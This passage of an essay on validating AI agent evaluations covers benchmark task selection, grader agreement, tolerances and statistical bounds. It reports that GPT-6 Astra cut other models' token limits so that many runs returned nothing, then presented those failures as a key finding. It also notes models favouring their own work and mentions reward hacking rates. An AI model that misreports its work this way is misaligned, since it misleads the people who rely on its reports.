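Schultzberg assumes that past interventions and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution of true effects on the score and the outcome. He calls this the strongest assumption in his paper, because it requires past interventions to share one relationship between score and outcome and the next intervention to follow it. A team with a hundred past prompt edits has little reason to expect its first switch to another company's model to follow the same relationship.

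In the earlier example of small edits and new tools, two unrelated sets of effects produced an R² of 0.81. Measured from the overall average, the edits average −3 on both measures and the new tools average +3. Within each kind, each measure has a variance of 1 and the covariance is 0. The difference between the averages adds 9 to each of these, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10). The score only distinguishes edits from new tools, which the team could already do.

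Schultzberg also simulated two classes of changes, one meant to resemble prompt edits (R² = 0.72) and the other model swaps (R² = 0.02). Pooling them gave an R² of 0.27, which is inaccurate for both classes. He then applied the release rule fitted to the pooled data, with a risk limit of 5%, to the simulated model swaps, where the score was nearly useless. The rule released 9.8% of them, and 10.6% of those released did not help users, about twice the permitted share. A rule fitted to the model swaps alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test.

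He regards validating benchmarks across many models as the extreme case of pooling. These models often differ so much in capability that almost any sensible test will rank them roughly correctly. Such a ranking is weak evidence that the test can measure the effect of a small revision to one model.

Schultzberg proposes two checks. One compares the slope between score and outcome across classes, and the other tests whether the fitted line predicts changes left out of the fit. Both would miss the problem in the example with an R² of 0.81 if the team ran them on the combined record. The slopes match because they are zero in both classes, and the combined line correctly predicts new changes from the same mixture, on average. To expose the problem, the team would have to run the prediction check separately within each class.

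A team should therefore define its classes before it looks at the results, and never combine them to get a larger sample. Each class will then contain few changes. With 20 changes, an observed R² of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.82, even if the team has measured every effect without noise. Broader classes would supply enough data to estimate the relationship, but would make exchangeability less plausible.

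### How three benchmarks choose their tasks

*GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks in O*NET, a US government database, were digital, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. GPT-4o classified these tasks. Professionals then wrote the benchmark's tasks based on their own work.

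*GDPval* covers a wide range of office work but does not sample it randomly. The public subset of 220 tasks covers 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. It has five tasks for each of the 44 occupations, so a simple average gives every occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. *GDPval* leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, on proprietary software or on much unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are also unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length on average and left it to work out what it needed.

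*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) draws on the same federal system of occupations but aims to cover every industry whose work isn't physical. More than 250 experts helped develop over 1,000 tasks in 55 subfields. Each task must have a verifiable outcome, and *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the benchmark among those graded by rules. Rule-based grading makes the results reproducible but again favours tasks that suit it. The collection grows as it adds industries, so scores from different dates may describe different populations unless someone recomputes them on the shared tasks.

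Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call both benchmarks' selection by share of GDP "a mistake", because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can profitably use the most capable models. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

| | *GDPval* | *Agents' Last Exam* | *GDPx* |
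|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for choosing fields | Share of GDP and total wages | All non-physical industries | Expected value of frontier AI |
| Fields | 44 occupations | 55 subfields | 11 domains |
| Tasks | 1,320 | Over 1,000 and growing | 206 |
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work | Industry experts | 14 specialised data companies |

The best selection of tasks depends on how the results will be used. An economist who wants to know how much office work AI could do needs something like *GDPval*, with each task weighted by how common it is. A company choosing a model for chip design will learn more from *GDPx*. Neither benchmark can substitute for the other, and a single ranking of "general ability" from either one hides how much it depends on which tasks were selected.

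*GDPx* also selects for difficult tasks. The best model scored 12% at launch, which Kan and colleagues consider a strength because it leaves room to distinguish future models. But if designers look for tasks that current models fail, the score no longer estimates how much of a field's ordinary work a model can do, since a model can fail these tasks and still do well on routine ones. The same applies to the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, where agents fully pass less than 1% of tasks on average.

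### Success without a fixed definition

Even when people agree on a set of tasks, they may disagree about which results are good enough. Maintainers, for example, rejected a third of the human-written code that their own projects had merged. Agreement is harder on open-ended work because many different results can be acceptable.

Epoch AI built an evaluation from tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results by hand, using the criteria it applies to employees' work, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Every task still counted as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it.

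The missing 35% may also be the harder part. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output to so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can still earn rubric credit for a clear question and a tidy analysis, even though its main conclusion is wrong.

The ranking of the next versions of these models depends on the measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a 17-point difference between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the same two models in the opposite order.

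| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's benchmark index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Criteria met on Epoch's work tasks | 65% | 82% |
| Epoch tasks done to an employee's standard | None | None |
| *GDPx* | 19.3% | 16.4% |

The 17-point gap exists only if partial credit counts. Someone who wants work that needs no revision would call the models equal, since neither delivered any. The *GDPx* difference is smaller than its sampling error, which is about five points either way with 206 tasks. Epoch's evaluation covers a few kinds of work at one research organisation, so a handful of tasks could account for much of the gap there. Still, models that tie on a benchmark index can differ in a way that matters to one employer.

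The previous pair had shown no such conflict. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which fits their equal scores on the work tasks. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An overall index averages over such differences, and its weights may not match any particular employer's work.

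Whether a result counts as a success depends on the standard as well as the model. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though no model met the employee standard on any task. An organisation that usually hires contractors for that work could reasonably count the data centre analysis as a success. Models could not reliably judge whether their own work met a standard, because they preferred it to better work by people.

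Epoch also changes the task population as models improve. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch had kept charting as a sixth category with a perfect score, the October average would have been about 71% instead of 65%. An evaluation that drops each task once a model masters it will never show that the whole job is nearly automated.

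### Experts who disagree

*GDPval* asks experts to compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. GPT-5 won 39% of the comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Other experts graded a sample of the losses. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, preferred GPT-5's version in 23%, and found most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's. At most about 18% of GPT-5's results were therefore unusable. Its success rate is 39% if success means beating a professional and at least about 82% if it means producing something usable.

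*GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with experts on 65.7% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 70.8%. This gap can understate the difference in accuracy between the grader and an expert, because experts also make mistakes. If every comparison has a correct answer and experts err independently, two experts who are each right 82% of the time will agree on about 71% of comparisons, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A perfect grader would agree with either of them 82% of the time, which is more often than they agree with each other. By the same arithmetic, the automated grader would be right about 74% of the time, eight points less than an expert.

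The agreement scale also inflates the scores of weak graders. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts. A grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. One that always preferred the professional would score very well on GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons. This helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell apart from a professional's.

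The grader is based on GPT-5 and was least reliable on strong OpenAI models, probably because it gave higher scores to work like its own. Those are the models that OpenAI would most want to compare. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, including those that needed the internet or a programming language other than Python. An average over the remaining 208 therefore describes a slightly different population of tasks.

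Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues more broadly that *GDPval* must be missing something about real jobs, because GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. That may be true, given how much *GDPval* leaves out, but muted economic effects are weak evidence for it because companies also need time to reorganise their work. OpenAI notes that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing the benchmark would require comparing its scores with the results of firms that have already given the same tasks to agents.

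### Tolerances set by scientists

Horstmann and colleagues define success by a practical question: would a scientist trust the agent's solution and use it in place of their own? They divided the fly analysis into seven stages and turned the question into numerical criteria. Where correct labels exist, as for whether a fly is walking, the agent passes if

agent's score ≥ (1 − ε) × scientist's score

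Where no labels exist, the scientist's own output is the reference, and every value the agent produces must be within a tolerance ε of it. Specialists help set ε for each stage, based on how much valid solutions vary and how sensitive later stages are to errors. Reasonable changes to ε hardly affected the results.

Setting ε well takes expertise. Horstmann and colleagues cite a cell-counting task in ScienceAgentBench that allows an average error of 30 cells, although some images contain as few as nine. An agent could pass with a count that no biologist would use. Experts also make mistakes. Checking the tasks exposed bugs in the scientists' reference solutions that had survived peer review, and an agent that did the calculation correctly would have failed against those references.

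They recommend measuring how much two scientists differ on the same stage as a principled way to set the tolerance ε, but they did not take this measurement. If two scientists' outputs differ by more than ε, the test would reject one scientist's work.

*LH-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as turning a design into a web page. To help graders agree, experts write each criterion to refer to something a grader can verify in the finished files or the record of the run, rather than to a vague notion of quality. But a page can meet every such criterion and still be awkward. Epoch's designers might have said the same of the graph that Fable 5.1 crammed with too much information.

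### Methods for reducing the problem

The easiest improvement is to define the target class of tasks in advance, as researchers set eligibility criteria before a clinical trial. For the support agent, the class might be refund requests in English from retail customers, where the agent can read the order database. Evaluators should also specify who decides what counts as success. This doesn't make the evaluation valid, but it lets users see when a new task falls outside the class.

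Sampling tasks from usage logs makes the sample resemble real demand. *ShellBench* (2026) bases all its tasks on requests that users made in a personal context, unlike the seven sets of professional tasks in its comparison. But users mostly ask an agent for things they think it can do, so the logs contain few of the tasks they would delegate to a better one. Requests change as the agent improves, so a sample from last month's logs is least useful just after a large improvement.

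If the mix changes but each kind of task stays the same, a team can reweight its results:

overall success = sum over task types of (share of new tasks × success rate on that type)

For the refund and advice requests, correcting each type with the judge's accuracy on that type gives 50% for both, and therefore 50% for any mix of the two. However, reweighting to a new mix can make the estimate less precise. If experts have labelled 400 refund runs and 100 advice runs, and advice now makes up 80% of the work, the margin of error grows from ±4.4 to ±7.9 points, the same as with about 154 labels from the new mix. Reweighting also cannot correct for a type that is missing from the sample.

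Audits by task type show which types need separate error rates for the judge, and they can be fairly small if the differences are large. Among 30 failed advice runs, a judge with a specificity of 0.60 would wrongly pass 12 on average, while one with a specificity of 0.95 would pass one or two. A team that treats six or more false passes as a warning would misclassify either judge less than 1% of the time. If half of all runs fail, the team needs about 60 expert reviews per type to find 30 failures. *GDPval*'s graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a task for the first time, at a cost of about $86, so 60 such reviews would cost roughly $5,200. Auditing ten task types would cost roughly $52,000, and detecting a difference of only five percentage points would take a much larger audit.

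When a team doesn't know the mix, it can report bounds. If the judge passes 61.5% of runs and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity between 0.60 and 0.95, the true success rate is between 43% and 66%. That range contains the right answer, which the correction with old labels missed.

Bounds can also account for tasks that nobody has tested. If an evaluation covers a share c of the work and the agent succeeds at a rate p on that share, its overall success rate lies between c × p and c × p + (1 − c). With 90% coverage and a success rate of 50%, the range is 45% to 55%. The public part of *GDPval* covers 14% of O*NET tasks, so the same success rate would give a range of 7% to 93% if all O*NET tasks were equally common. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how closely the untested work resembles the tested work.

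### Narrow classes and general certificates

Useful validation is possible when a class of tasks is narrow, the mix of tasks is stable and someone can observe the outcome. Nubank's card-delivery agent comes close, because customers ask it about one kind of problem and the bank can record what happens next. The fly study includes a similarly narrow stage, which computes features of the flies' behaviour. The prompt supplies the equations, specialists have agreed on the tolerance, and nearly every agent passed. A laboratory could use such a test to decide whether to let an agent write that part of its software, but would have to repeat the test when the agent or the recording equipment changed.

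The mathematical part of the argument against any general certificate is that results on the tested tasks alone cannot rule out complete failure on other kinds of task. Schultzberg considers a team that releases high-scoring changes without testing them. For any failure rate between 0% and 100%, he constructs a scenario that matches all of the team's A/B tests and has exactly that failure rate among the untested releases. The same construction works for kinds of task that an evaluation leaves out.

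This standard still allows inference from a sample when there is reason to expect other cases to resemble it. Doctors apply trial results to new patients daily, but they have some knowledge of how a drug works and why one patient's body should respond like another's. Developers know much less about why an agent succeeds, and performance on one set of tasks has often been a poor guide to performance on another, as with Claude Opus 4.5's rates of reward hacking.

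Horstmann and colleagues found that success rates on the same task can depend on the setting. Most agents reliably aligned the flies' tracks and located their body parts when each stage was a separate task. When the agents had to carry out all seven stages in one run, with the same instructions for each, they passed those two stages less often. Errors from earlier stages can't explain the drop, because the tests scored these two stages independently of what came before. A laboratory that had validated an agent stage by stage would have overestimated how well the agent could do the whole analysis.
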